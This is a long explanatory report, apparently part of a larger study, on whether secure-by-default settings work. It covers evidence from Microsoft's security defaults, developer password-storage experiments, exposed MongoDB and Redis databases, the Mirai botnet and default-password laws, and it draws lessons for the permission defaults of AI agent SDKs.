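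In 2019 Microsoft introduced "security defaults", which turn on multi-factor authentication for each new tenant (a customer organisation's account). Use of multi-factor authentication rose to more than 25%, although the pandemic also changed how people worked. Microsoft began extending the defaults to existing tenants in 2022, and by November 2023 use was just over 37%. More than 80% of new tenants had kept the defaults on, as had more than 94% of the existing tenants that received them.

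This is good evidence that administrators often keep a restrictive default even when it adds a step for their colleagues. But for the 94% figure, Microsoft chose existing tenants that had never changed their security settings, many of them small organisations with simple needs. Their administrators were probably more likely than most to keep the default.

Tenants may also turn security defaults off to replace them with something stricter. Microsoft counted roughly 60,000 new tenants that were the first to receive the defaults, and only a few hundred opted out, mostly to use Conditional Access, its tool for writing more detailed rules. That is under 2%, whereas the later figure allows for an opt-out rate of almost 20%. Tenants may drop the defaults as they grow, or the later ones may have had different needs from the start. A count of agent developers who changed defaults would likewise include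 both those who wrote careful rules for each tool and those who switched off every approval prompt.

Microsoft also reports that tenants with security defaults have 80% fewer account compromises than tenants without them. Microsoft didn't randomly assign the defaults, so some of the difference may come from the kind of organisation that keeps them. The protection was also incomplete, because users could postpone registering a second factor for 14 days. In December 2024 Microsoft began removing that option, starting with new tenants.

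Microsoft had gone further with consumer accounts in 2013, setting a 60-day limit after which it blocks sign-ins until the user adds a second factor. Every account older than that now has one. The company couldn't do the same for business customers at the time because they controlled their own policies. Agent vendors are in a similar position with builders who run an SDK on their own machines.

### Programmers and passwords

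Administrators mostly choose between settings that others built, but programmers can also leave out a safeguard. A series of experiments that began at the University of Bonn shows how often they do.

In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) paid 40 computer science students €100 each to spend up to eight hours writing the registration code for a social network. The researchers wanted to see whether the students would hash the passwords, or scramble them in a way that is hard to reverse, so that someone who steals the database can't simply read them.

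Half the students used Spring, a programming framework with ready-made functions for secure password storage that a developer has to find and call. The other half used JSF, where they had to put the protection together themselves. Within each group, the researchers told half the students to store passwords securely and told the rest that the study was about the usability of programming tools.

None of the 20 students without the security instruction stored the passwords securely, and only two tried. Of the 20 who received it, 12 succeeded, including seven of the ten using Spring and five of the ten using JSF. The standard was low, since any hash function counted as secure.

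Like the approval option on OpenAI's refund tool, Spring's password protection is off until a developer turns it on, and it did nothing for students who weren't trying to make their code secure. The experiment shows that students rarely moved away from an unsafe default. It can't show how many would have kept a safe one, because neither framework protected passwords automatically.

Eight of the 20 students without the instruction didn't know that this protection mattered. Three said they cared more about getting the code to work, and two said security wasn't part of the task. Some may have been careless because they knew no real users would register.

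In *Don't Blame Developers!*, Naiakshina (2020) describes a follow-up study to test that last possibility. The researchers hired 43 freelancers and told them they were working for a start-up that had recently lost a developer. The freelancers behaved much like the students. A further 36 developers employed by companies did better, but they too stored passwords more securely when the researchers told them to. Naiakshina also reports that framework choice made a significant difference among students and company developers. The freelancers all used JSF, so frameworks could not be compared in that group.

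Programmers now have AI assistants that can write code to hash passwords. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, gave a similar task to 80 freelancers, 20 in each of four groups, between February and June 2024. The table shows how many stored passwords as plain text in their first submission.

| Instruction to the freelancer | Stored plain text at first |
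|---|---|
| None about security or AI | 15 of 20 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 |
| Both | 6 of 20 |

(The paper's text gives seven for the last group, but its results for individual participants show six, which also fits its total of 41.)

Telling the freelancers to use AI didn't help by itself, because they mostly asked the assistants for working code. The researchers then asked the 41 people with plain-text solutions to fix them, and 35 did. Several of the others thought their passwords were already safe because they had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Today's models are much stronger than those of early 2024 and may well hash passwords without being asked. Even so, a model that writes an agent's permission settings could produce insecure ones if a hurried developer asks only for an agent that works.

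Yardim and colleagues also recorded the screens of 21 students doing the task in a laboratory. Some tried to import a secure password library, ran into set-up errors and switched to a less secure method that needed no installation. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the situation of a builder whose SDK refuses a tool call, because the students gave up the safer option when it held them up.

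Developers are also poor judges of what they would have done without a reminder. In the 2024 experiment, 31 of the 40 freelancers who were given a security instruction said they would have stored passwords securely anyway, but 15 of the 20 who received no instruction stored them in plain text. If a vendor surveys builders about their permission settings, the answers will probably make those settings sound more secure than they are.

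### Libraries and copied examples

Naiakshina and colleagues describe a study in which Acar and colleagues recruited Python developers through GitHub and gave each developer one of five cryptographic libraries to use for a set of security tasks. Simple libraries helped, but developers also needed documentation with plenty of examples. With most of the libraries, fewer than 80% of solutions were secure, and 20% of the working solutions were insecure even though their developers believed they were secure.

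In another experiment, Acar and colleagues gave 54 developers an unfinished Android app and varied the reference material. Those who used Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, wrote less secure code than the others. The Bonn students also copied code, but everyone in the 2018 experiment who pasted in password code submitted a secure solution, according to Yardim and colleagues. So copying can make code more or less secure, depending on the example. An SDK's quickstart page may influence builders as much as its formal defaults, and the vendor controls both.

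Finifter and Wagner found the most encouraging evidence for secure defaults when they compared nine versions of the same web application, written in three programming languages. The language made no difference to the number of security flaws, but protections that a framework applied automatically did prevent flaws, except in password storage. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers can keep a protection that works in the background without disrupting their code.

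### A default that slows the builder down

Most of these studies measured a single choice that people could then forget about. A restrictive agent default can interrupt a builder dozens of times in an afternoon of testing, and then interrupt the clerk who uses the agent every day. None of the studies tested repeated interruptions like these, but they support some predictions.

A permissive default should last a long time. The agent works without any change to its permission settings, so builders have no reason to open them, and the password experiments suggest that few will do so unprompted. If the shop builds its agent on OpenAI's SDK, the refund tool will probably still be issuing refunds without approval a year later, unless something goes wrong or somebody asks about it.

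When an SDK refuses every call to the shop's tools, the developer has to change the default to get a useful agent, and the easiest working alternative becomes the real default. If the first search result is advice to turn on bypass mode, many builders will follow it. If the error message includes a few lines of code that allow the email and order tools but send refunds to the clerk, more of them should end up with a sensible agent. This is partly a guess, because researchers have rarely varied the effort involved, but it fits the behavior of the students who gave up on secure libraries.

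The hardest case to predict is a default that lets the agent work but requires approval for each refund. Judging by the pension figures, some people who accept a default will reject it when it becomes a burden, and more will do so each time. Judging by Microsoft's figures, most administrators will put up with an extra step. How often the prompt appears may matter more than whether it is on by default. The shop seems closer to the pension case if the clerk sees 300 prompts a day, and to Microsoft's if the agent asks only about the three or four largest refunds.

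An SDK could also set no default and refuse to start until the developer has stated, for each tool, whether it needs approval. White and colleagues cite an online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein in which 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when donation was the default, 42% when it wasn't, and 79% when there was no default and they had to answer. The password studies also give some support to requiring a choice, since a single sentence about security changed what most of the freelancers did. But a developer with a deadline could still answer "no" for all three tools, because approvals slow down work and agreeing to be an organ donor doesn't.

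Researchers do not appear to have published a trial that randomly assigned different SDK defaults to builders and tracked what they did. Anthropic's usage data from Claude Code are probably the nearest substitute, though they mostly concern developers answering prompts in a finished product. A vendor could run such a trial on new accounts if it told builders which setting they had. It would need to follow them for months and record whether the default was still on and which tools each builder had exempted from approval.

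## What happened when databases shipped open to the network?

Around 2010, several new databases shipped with default settings that let anyone who could reach the machine read or erase the data. Their developers later tightened those settings, and researchers scanned the internet before and after, which made the change an unplanned trial of the new defaults. The tighter defaults probably helped a good deal, but they arrived late, and many people undid them.

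### Listening on every interface

A database normally runs as a server, a program that waits for other programs to connect and request data. Its computer receives traffic through several network interfaces. One of them, localhost (127.0.0.1), carries traffic only between programs on that computer, while the others connect it to the office network or the internet. If the database listens only on localhost, no other machine can connect to it directly. If it listens on all interfaces, written as 0.0.0.0, any computer that can reach the machine can connect. Anyone who connects then controls the data if the database doesn't require a password.

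An open default suits a developer trying out a database on a laptop. Her program connects at once, even from a second machine on her desk, and her router blocks connections from the internet. But if she copies the same set-up to a cloud server with a public address, anyone on the internet can connect too.

antirez, in *An Overview of Redis Security*, slides from 2016, gives the reasoning behind the open default in Redis, the database he wrote. (antirez is the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo.) He wanted Redis to work without a configuration file because first impressions matter to users, and he expected owners to keep it away from untrusted networks.

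By contrast, two older databases, MySQL and PostgreSQL, listened only on localhost and had some form of login by default, as Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* pointed out in July 2015. Shodan is a search engine for internet-connected devices and servers.

### MongoDB's partial fix

MongoDB's early versions listened on all network interfaces and required no password. Fedora, a version of Linux, limited its own copy to local connections in March 2011, when McCallum's *make mongod bind to localhost by default* added one line to the configuration file. In February 2012, Roman Shtylman opened a ticket in MongoDB's bug tracker asking that the Debian Linux package expose the database only if the user requested it. The ticket was labeled "critical" but has only two votes. MongoDB fixed this more than two years later, in version 2.6.

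The safer default reached only some users. According to MongoDB's manual, in versions 2.6 to 3.4 only the official RPM and DEB packages, the installers for the main families of Linux, made the database listen on localhost by default. Other downloads left it listening on all network interfaces. The packages stored the setting in their configuration file rather than in the program itself, so it didn't protect owners who kept an older file.

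The number of open databases stayed high. SecurityWeek's *Thousands of MongoDB Databases Found Exposed on the Internet* reported that three students at Saarland University found nearly 40,000 in February 2015, including one that belonged to a French telecommunications provider. In July, Shodan counted nearly 30,000, which held 595 terabytes of data. In December, Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* put the number at 35,000 or more. According to the security company Duo, researchers came across hundreds of servers where vandals had already created a database named DELETED_BECAUSE_YOU_DIDNT_PASSWORD_PROTECT_YOUR_MONGODB.

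### The ransom attacks

Just before Christmas 2016, attackers began holding open databases for ransom. They scanned for open servers, connected, erased the data and left a note demanding bitcoin for its return. *The MongoDB hack and the importance of secure defaults* (Kadlec, 2017) reports that by January 10, 2017, attackers had hit more than 28,000 MongoDB databases and at least 20 companies had paid. Some attackers had kept no copy, so victims who paid them did not get their data back.

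In *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017), the security company Rapid7 describes a scan from that month that found about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet. Rapid7 judged that attackers held half of them, which matches Kadlec's figure, as well as 58% of about 18,000 Elasticsearch servers and 10% of about 4,500 servers running CouchDB, another database with an open default. Later reports put the number of MongoDB servers held by attackers higher, at more than 33,000 according to SecurityWeek.

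A second wave followed in September 2017, when one group alone hit 22,000 servers, according to Trend Micro's *Hacking Groups Attack More than 20 Thousand MongoDB Databases*. Two researchers who kept a public tally had recorded 275 payments totaling about $110,000, a small sum for the number of databases destroyed.

In December 2017, MongoDB 3.6 moved the localhost setting into the program, so every new copy had it, but a password remained optional. MongoDB's technology chief, Eliot Horowitz, told The Next Web that the company couldn't help owners who turned on networking without a login, but "we'd hope that people think about it a little" (*MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default*, 2017).

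### Why the full fix took so long

MongoDB had known about the problem since at least 2012, and researchers publicized it throughout 2015. *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features* and an earlier post, both by Ottenheimer, who led the company's product security, don't explain the delay, but they offer some clues. In September 2017 he stressed that the localhost setting had been in the most popular packages since 2.6, so the company may have thought it had already dealt with most of the risk. He also credits the product's wide adoption to how easy it was to install.

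Changing the program would also break working systems. Large MongoDB installations spread data across several servers that must connect to one another. MongoDB's *Make JSTests use the localhost network interface* records that the company's own test clusters ran into this problem, and that developers had to add the 0.0.0.0 setting in many places to keep the tests running. Customers with similar clusters would have had to do the same.

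Until the ransom attacks, the owner of an open database often didn't know anything was wrong, and the people whose records it held were even less likely to find out. The attacks made the loss obvious to the owner, and MongoDB shipped the full fix within a year. That timing suggests the attacks forced the change, though MongoDB may have already planned it.

### Redis, Elasticsearch and memcached

By late 2015, the sample configuration file for Redis restricted it to localhost, but Redis still listened on every network interface if someone started it without the file. In a blog post, Redis's creator, antirez, doubted that the file would help much, because users who couldn't connect from another machine would delete the line that restricted it and restart. He also showed that he could take over his own laptop through an open Redis server in about five seconds. He meant this as a warning to owners,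 but attackers copied the method. Haber (2015) thought the post had probably set off that winter's break-ins, writing in *3 Critical Points about Security* on the Redis company's blog.

antirez felt responsible and designed a default that he hoped users would be less likely to undo. Redis 3.2 introduced protected mode, which applies if the owner has set neither a password nor an address to listen on. Redis then still accepts a connection from outside, but replies only with an error message that explains the refusal and lists ways to fix it. A user who sees "connection refused" has to search the web for a remedy, and may well find a bad one.

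Price was also an obstacle to securing Elasticsearch, a database for searching text. Its developer, Elastic, offered login, user roles and encrypted traffic only in a paid subscription until May 2019, more than two years after attackers had taken over thousands of its users' servers. Under the definition that CISA and its partners later published, a product isn't secure by default if its security features cost extra.

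Elastic made these features free in versions 6.8.0 and 7.1.0, and announced the change together with a new tool for running Elasticsearch on clusters. Competition may have influenced the decision more than the attacks did. Packt Hub quotes a user who had nearly switched to Amazon's free distribution to get the same features, and who guessed that pressure from Amazon had led to the change. Owners still had to turn security on themselves until version 8.0, released in 2022, which turns it on automatically and generates a different password and encryption keys for each installation.

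Attackers used open servers running memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory, to harm outsiders. Memcached accepted requests over UDP, a protocol that lets senders forge the return address. An attacker could send a small request that appeared to come from a victim, and the server would send the victim a much larger reply. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-1000115* cites reports of replies 50,000 times the size of the request. Attackers knocked websites offline this way in late February 2018, and memcached's developers turned UDP off by default within days.

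Memcached's developers could act quickly because few people would notice. *New Active Exploit* (Satchell, 2018) quotes their explanation that UDP had been popular many years earlier, when TCP was relatively slow, and that they knew of few recent users. The developers of Redis and MongoDB, by contrast, had to restrict connections that many customers relied on every day, and an agent vendor that restricts shell commands or refunds is in the same position.

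### Did the new defaults reduce exposure?

In the latest large count of open MongoDB databases, *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026), a researcher at the security company Flare used Shodan to find more than 200,000 MongoDB servers on the internet in January 2026. About 3,100 of them had no access control. The table compares this with earlier counts, including one by the security company BinaryEdge, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015).

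| Date | Counted by | MongoDB servers open without a login |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Saarland University students | Nearly 40,000 |
| July 2015 | Shodan | Nearly 30,000 |
| August 2015 | BinaryEdge | More than 39,000 |
| December 2015 | Shodan | At least 35,000 |
| January 2026 | Flare, using Shodan | About 3,100 |

The number of open databases fell by about 90% between the two Shodan-based counts of July 2015 and January 2026. The new default probably caused some of the drop, but nobody has measured how much. The ransom attacks destroyed many open databases and must have frightened other owners into adding a password. Some customers also moved to hosted services such as MongoDB's Atlas, where the company sets up the security. The researchers may also have defined "open" slightly differently in the two counts.

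Comparing products gives better evidence about defaults. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) reports a June 2021 scan of the whole IPv4 internet, about 3.5 billion addresses, for 18 tools for administering websites, clusters and code. Like an open database, such a tool gives a stranger control if it has no login.

Among the copies the researchers could reach, 74% of Docker, 60% of Hadoop and 59% of Nomad, three cluster tools with open defaults, had no protection. For Kubernetes and Consul, two cluster tools with safe defaults, the figures were 0.1% and 2%. The gap was smaller for Zeppelin and GoCD, which also had open defaults but were unprotected in 8% and 6% of cases. Different kinds of people run these products, so the default can't explain every difference, but no tool that had always been safe by default was unprotected in more than 4% of cases.

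Redis's safe default, protected mode, became less effective over time. A few months after it appeared, antirez found 2,429 servers running version 3.2 on Shodan, and only three of them were really open. By mid-2018, antirez had learned that a great many servers running the newer version 4.0 were open, though fewer than with version 3.0.

Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) reported that an April 2020 scan found 102,801 Redis servers. Of these, 75% required a login, 9% were in protected mode, and 13% (13,590) disclosed their version number and other details to anyone who connected. BinaryEdge had found 35,330 open servers in 2015, so exposure had probably fallen, although the two companies used different methods.

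But according to Rapid7's list of the thirty most common versions on those open servers, about 56% were running 3.2 or later, which includes protected mode. On most of these, someone must have turned protected mode off or specified an address to listen on, which also disables it. That person may not have been the owner, because antirez heard of ready-made machine images whose installation script removed protected mode to spare users the annoyance.

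*NoSQL Breakdown* (Carminati, Polino and Zanero, 2020) reports a scan of 67.7 million addresses at several cloud providers between October 2019 and March 2020. The researchers found 12,276 misconfigured databases, about one for every 5,500 addresses. They linked 742 websites to databases that anyone could alter, so an attacker could have tampered with what visitors to those sites saw.

Attacks have continued even though fewer databases are open. In *All Your Database Are Belong to Us* (2025), van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues studied 60,427 servers that attackers ransomed over three years. They counted about 6,000 new victims in March 2024, 60% more than a year earlier. Attackers found the researchers' decoy servers within 14 hours. In Morag's 2026 count, 1,416 of the 3,100 open MongoDB servers already contained a ransom note.

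### Old installations and other people's packages

A new default usually protects only new installations. In December 2015, Shodan found that the five most common MongoDB versions on open servers were three from the old 2.4 series, with about 7,000 servers, and two from the newer 3.0 series, with about 4,300. Shodan suggested that some owners of the newer versions had upgraded but kept their old configuration files. When Elastic turned security on by default in version 8.0, it left upgraded clusters as they were to avoid breaking them.

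Owners also rarely go back to fix a running system. Karl and colleagues checked the 4,221 unprotected tools from their scan every three hours for four weeks, and more than half were still open at the end. Most of the rest had gone offline or behind a firewall, and only 139 had become secure while staying online. Security software may not warn the owner, because an open default isn't a bug in the code. One leading commercial scanner detected only five of the 18 problems, and another detected only three.

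Microsoft could turn on its security defaults for existing customers because it runs the service, but the developer of a library has to wait for people to upgrade. A builder who stays on an old version of the Claude Agent SDK doesn't get the newer, stricter starting mode, and may not know it exists.

Most people also get software through someone other than its developer, and each of those intermediaries can change the default. Sometimes this helps, as when Fedora protected MongoDB's users three years before the company did. But in *MongoDB Security & Defaults* (Brown, 2015), an exchange on a Fedora mailing list, the packager admits that he removed the localhost setting by accident while tidying the configuration files, because he had misread MongoDB's documentation. He fixed it as soon as someone told him.

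Gentoo, another version of Linux, took longer to deal with memcached. On March 1, 2018, Böck (2018) reported in *net-misc/memcached should not listen on UDP port by default* that Gentoo's start-up script explicitly turned UDP on, so the new default set by memcached's developers had no effect. Colleagues agreed on a fix the next day, but in August 2020 someone was still asking the maintainers to make it.

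Container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, spread settings the same way. Inside a container, localhost means the container itself, so an application in another container can't reach a database that listens only on localhost. People usually fix this by making the database listen on 0.0.0.0. Morag found 763 images on Docker Hub, a public library of containers, that started MongoDB this way and required no login. Most had only a few hundred downloads, but two projects had more than 15,000 each. The setting is harmless until the owner connects the container's port to the outside, which people often do to get the application working.

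An agent SDK's equivalents of these packages are starter templates, container images, versions in other programming languages and the quickstart code. The vendor can fix only the ones it publishes.

### When the quickest fix is the unsafe one

Many people undid these defaults because something had stopped working and the unsafe fix was the easiest to find. Jupyter Notebook, a tool for running code in a web browser, began to require a password by default in December 2016, and users who had worked without one for years were locked out. Karl and colleagues traced many of the insecure copies to releases from shortly after the change. The accepted answer to a Stack Overflow question with more than 80,000 views gave instructions for removing the password, along with a warning that doing so was very unsafe.

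MongoDB itself recommended the unsafe fix in a note beside the localhost line of its configuration file. Users who wanted the database to listen on all interfaces were told to comment out the line, which takes a single # character. This stopped working in version 3.6, which listened only on localhost unless the user specified another address. MongoDB later corrected the note.

Even protected mode in Redis, the most carefully explained of these defaults, has this weakness. Its error message lists four remedies, and the first three turn protected mode off. A hurried reader will probably take the first, though it comes with a warning to make sure the server isn't accessible from the internet. Only the fourth includes setting a password, which would restore the connection and keep strangers out.

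*Database security and defaults*, a post on a RavenDB developer's blog, describes a plan for version 4.0 of that database to require a login whenever the owner set it to listen beyond localhost, unless the owner explicitly overrode the requirement. Enabling remote connections in the ordinary way would then also protect the data.

Elastic reduced the work of setting up security. Elasticsearch 8.0 creates the password and encryption keys automatically, and the owner connects Kibana, its companion program, by pasting in a token. Some people will still turn security off, occasionally for good reasons. In *Can we update to 8.0 without enabling securitys*, a user whose servers are on a closed network, behind a separate login, asks how to keep it disabled.

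By 2018 antirez had concluded that a safe default that users can trivially disable reduces incidents by some percentage but doesn't make them rare. For Redis 6 he assumed that some servers would always be open, and planned to deny administrative commands to anyone who hadn't logged in. A stranger could still damage the data but would find it harder to take over the machine. The refund shop could similarly cap what its refund tool can pay out in a day, which would limit the loss even if a developer removed the approval step.

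## How were default passwords attacked by campaign and by law?

The ransom attacks of 2017 gave owners of open databases a reason to fix them, because the owners had lost their own data. Owners of cheap cameras and routers rarely had such a reason, because attacks on their devices mostly harmed other people. Many manufacturers gave every unit of a model the same factory password, which attackers used. The US government ran a campaign asking manufacturers to stop, while California, the UK and the EU passed laws. The campaign produced few verifiable results. The laws are clearer, largely because a shared password is easy to define, unlike a safe permission for an agent.

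### The Mirai botnet

A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker has taken over and controls remotely. The Mirai botnet appeared in August 2016 and consisted mostly of security cameras, video recorders and home routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) reconstructed its growth from seven months of monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses. Infected devices contacted random addresses to find new victims, and a quirk in Mirai's code made these messages recognizable.

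When Mirai found a device that accepted remote logins, it tried ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62. If one worked, another program logged in and installed Mirai, so at this stage the attackers didn't need to find a software flaw. The infected device then began searching for others. The passwords included "123456" and "password", and researchers traced some to particular products from companies such as Panasonic, Samsung and Xerox.

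Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September. By the time it peaked at 600,000 in late November, a new version was exploiting a flaw in the remote-management software of some routers, so shared passwords don't explain the peak. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* attributes all 600,000 infections to default passwords, but the timeline in the study he worked on contradicts this. The September figure is a better measure of what shared passwords made possible.

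A few companies' decisions had a large effect. The researchers could identify only about a third of the infected devices they examined, but the same manufacturers, including Dahua, Huawei and ZTE, came up repeatedly among those.

### Most victims didn't own the devices

Mirai's operators used the infected devices to flood websites and networks with traffic until they slowed down or failed. From late September 2016 to the end of February 2017, the researchers counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. About half the targets were in the United States. Most of the infected devices were elsewhere, including 41.5% in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam.

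One early target was the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime. The attack reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average attack on his site since 2012. Akamai, which had been protecting the site, withdrew its support, and Krebs had to move to a Google service.

In October, attackers hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites, and many people couldn't reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. The researchers think the attacker was targeting gaming services and disrupted Dyn's other customers by accident. The most frequent target was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, with 616 attacks. According to Bursztein, the man behind those attacks later confessed that a rival internet provider had paid him $10,000.

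Device owners mostly had no reason to notice an infection. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most infected devices searched for new victims at less than 250 bytes per second, a tiny amount of traffic, and the cameras presumably kept recording. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but another infected device could install it again if the password stayed the same.

One large exception was the November version of Mirai, which knocked about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's customers in Germany offline because a bug in the malware made their routers fail. Deutsche Telekom patched the routers soon afterwards. Its automatic update system made this possible, and the customers without internet access put pressure on it to act. The maker of a working camera in Colombia had no such pressure, because the people who couldn't reach PayPal weren't its customers.

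### CISA's argument against asking customers

CISA's April 2023 guidance, which defined secure by default, was meant to move the burden of security from customers to manufacturers. Under its three principles, manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be open and accountable about their products' weaknesses, and make senior leaders responsible for achieving this. In October 2023, CISA and a larger group of agencies expanded on these principles and described how companies could show they followed them.

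CISA applied these principles to passwords that December. Attackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard had broken into industrial controllers at US facilities using a four-digit default password available on public forums. CISA's *How Manufacturers Can Protect Customers by Eliminating Default Passwords* (2023) argued that years of evidence had shown that relying on thousands of customers to change their passwords was not enough. The alert links to a June 2013 US government warning about default passwords, so officials had been giving similar advice for a decade.

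CISA suggested that manufacturers replace default passwords with a unique set-up password for each unit, a temporary password that stops working once set-up is complete, or a requirement that the owner be physically present for the first login. It also told manufacturers to run field tests to see how customers use their products, and to make the secure route the easiest one. An agent vendor could run a similar field test by watching what builders do in the first hour after the SDK refuses a tool call.

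The alert gives no figures for its "years of evidence", but Shah and Sandvig's router study supports the argument. Far more owners had a recommended setting when it was the default than when experts urged them to switch to it.

### The 2024 pledge

In May 2024, CISA launched a voluntary pledge with 68 companies. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 by that November, and Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) put the number at about 300 the following April. Each company promised a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals:

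- more use of multi-factor authentication
- fewer default passwords
- fewer security flaws of at least one common type
- more customers installing security patches
- a published policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws
- fuller public records of known flaws
- better evidence for customers who need to investigate a break-in

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* defines a default password as one that all copies of a product share. A company could show progress by publishing how many of its products still had default passwords, or how many customers it had moved to something safer. This is a reasonable measure that anyone with access to the products could check.

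Under the goal on common flaws, CISA also suggests giving developers libraries that make a particular mistake impossible or much harder. An agent SDK has a similar role.

The pledge covered business software but not consumer or physical products, although companies could voluntarily show progress on those. It would therefore not have covered the cameras and routers in the Mirai botnet.

### What the signatories reported

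The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* collected accounts from five large signatories after six months. Amazon Web Services reported that, since April 2024, nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in multi-factor authentication for the first time. Microsoft had begun requiring it for several cloud services, and the security equipment seller Fortinet had turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices.

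The five companies reported much less about default passwords. Fortinet had eliminated them before signing. Okta, which manages company logins, considered the goal complete, and Sophos, another security company, said it had met the core requirements of all seven goals. None said how many products it had changed.

It is also hard to tell how much the pledge changed what companies did. Amazon considered itself "well aligned" with the goals on the day it signed, Sophos already required multi-factor authentication for all users, and Microsoft had been turning on its security defaults since 2019. Okta provides the best evidence of an effect. The commitment led it to look for exceptions to its own defaults, and it aimed to raise multi-factor authentication among customers' administrators from 91% to 100%.

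CISA did not enforce the pledge or check whether companies kept it. Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped run the campaign, told The Record that the agency planned to work with a civil-society organization that could assess progress independently. He left the agency a few months later, at the end of the Biden administration. In June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* linked to reports from only ten companies, and none of the report titles mentioned default passwords. Other companies may have published reports elsewhere.

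### For and against a voluntary pledge

Signatories liked the pledge's flexibility. Fortinet thought the goals were realistic for small companies and still left large ones room to improve, and Google called the pledge a great step forward while disagreeing with some details. Cable believed it was already having significant effects across the internet. A pledge can also start quickly, while a law may take years to pass and more to take effect.

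ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* pointed out that the pledge's goals weren't legally binding, and that companies might pick only the ones they liked and CISA could do little about it. An executive at the security company Trend Micro noted that the signatories were a very small fraction of the world's developers.

Companies had also helped to weaken the pledge. CISA's original version contained firmer commitments, and industry executives pushed back, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA promotes Secure by Design principles with industry pledge* reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, was happy that CISA had taken feedback. CISA might have attracted far fewer signatories without those changes. But the companies that signed were probably the ones already inclined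 to do most of the work, and a manufacturer of cheap cameras could ignore the pledge without consequence.

### The campaign loses its staff

By early 2025, some software companies were complaining that CISA was trying to regulate them without the authority. That March, BSA, a large software trade group, asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions" in cybersecurity, though it didn't name the campaign. In April the campaign's two remaining leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced they were leaving under the Trump administration's resignation offer. CISA's acting director told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve".

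Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) described wider staff losses that June, and CISA declined to say how many jobs were cut. The pledge depended on staff who could persuade companies to join and press them for results, so these departures damaged it more than they would have damaged a law.

The federal government could also influence companies as a large buyer of software. From 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose producers had attested to secure development practices. A January 2025 order by President Biden would have made suppliers submit evidence for CISA to check. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025, and in January 2026 the budget office withdrew the attestation requirement too, leaving each agency to decide what assurance to seek. The attestations mostly concerned how companies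 wrote their software rather than how they configured it for customers, but a similar purchasing rule could have covered default settings.

### Three laws

California's law, which took effect in January 2020, requires manufacturers of connected devices to include reasonable security features suited to the device. A device that people can log in to from outside their local network meets this standard if each unit has a unique preset password or if the owner must create new login details before first use. Strictly speaking, the law doesn't ban shared passwords, because the duty is vague and these are only two ways to be sure of meeting it.

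The UK's rule is stricter and has applied since April 29, 2024. Passwords on consumer connected devices must be unique to each unit or chosen by the user. Manufacturers can't use a simple counter, such as camera0001 and camera0002, or a password that someone could work out from public information. According to *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice for owners of home devices, the UK rule gives legal force to a provision in a European technical standard. In that standard, the provision doesn't apply while a device is still in its factory state, so a shared password may be acceptable if it only starts the set-up.

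The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products, including software sold on its own, but is less specific. It requires manufacturers to sell products "with a secure by default configuration" but, as *Am I Just Dumb?* explains, doesn't address passwords directly. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on secure defaults, takes this clause as evidence that regulators now accept the principle. Products must also protect against unauthorized access. A camera with a shared password would almost certainly fail these requirements, but so might many products with problems that nobody has listed in advance.

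The regulation became law in December 2024. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. The requirement for a secure default configuration applies from December 11, 2027.

As an exception, a manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration for a product made specially for that customer.

| Measure | Products covered | Rule about defaults | Consequence for a company that ignores it |
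|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's pledge, 2024 | Business software from companies that sign | Make measurable progress on removing shared passwords | None |
| California, 2020 | Connected devices | Reasonable security, which a unique password or a forced change satisfies | Public officials can sue, but customers can't sue under this law |
| UK, 2024 | Consumer connected devices | Password unique to each unit or chosen by the user | Fine of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
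| EU, from December 2027 | Most connected hardware and software | Secure by default, except for agreed custom products | Fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue |

The US has no equivalent national rule. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that in 2020 Congress set security standards only for devices the government buys, and that the national labelling program for consumer devices is optional.

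### Have the laws worked?

There is little enforcement by which to judge these laws. Neither California's government lawyers nor the UK regulator appears to have announced a penalty for a shared default password. This could mean that manufacturers comply or that officials rarely check. The EU can't yet penalize anyone for an insecure default, because its requirement hasn't taken effect. Consumer-protection and product-liability cases are a separate legal route.

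New devices seem to have improved. *Am I Just Dumb?* cites a survey of 270 consumer devices. The survey's researchers found manufacturers' documentation for 170 of them, and about eight of those (4.7%) had a documented default password, most often smart TVs. *Am I Just Dumb?* also looked closely at six other devices and found no shared passwords. One was a camera whose local account stays off until the owner creates a password.

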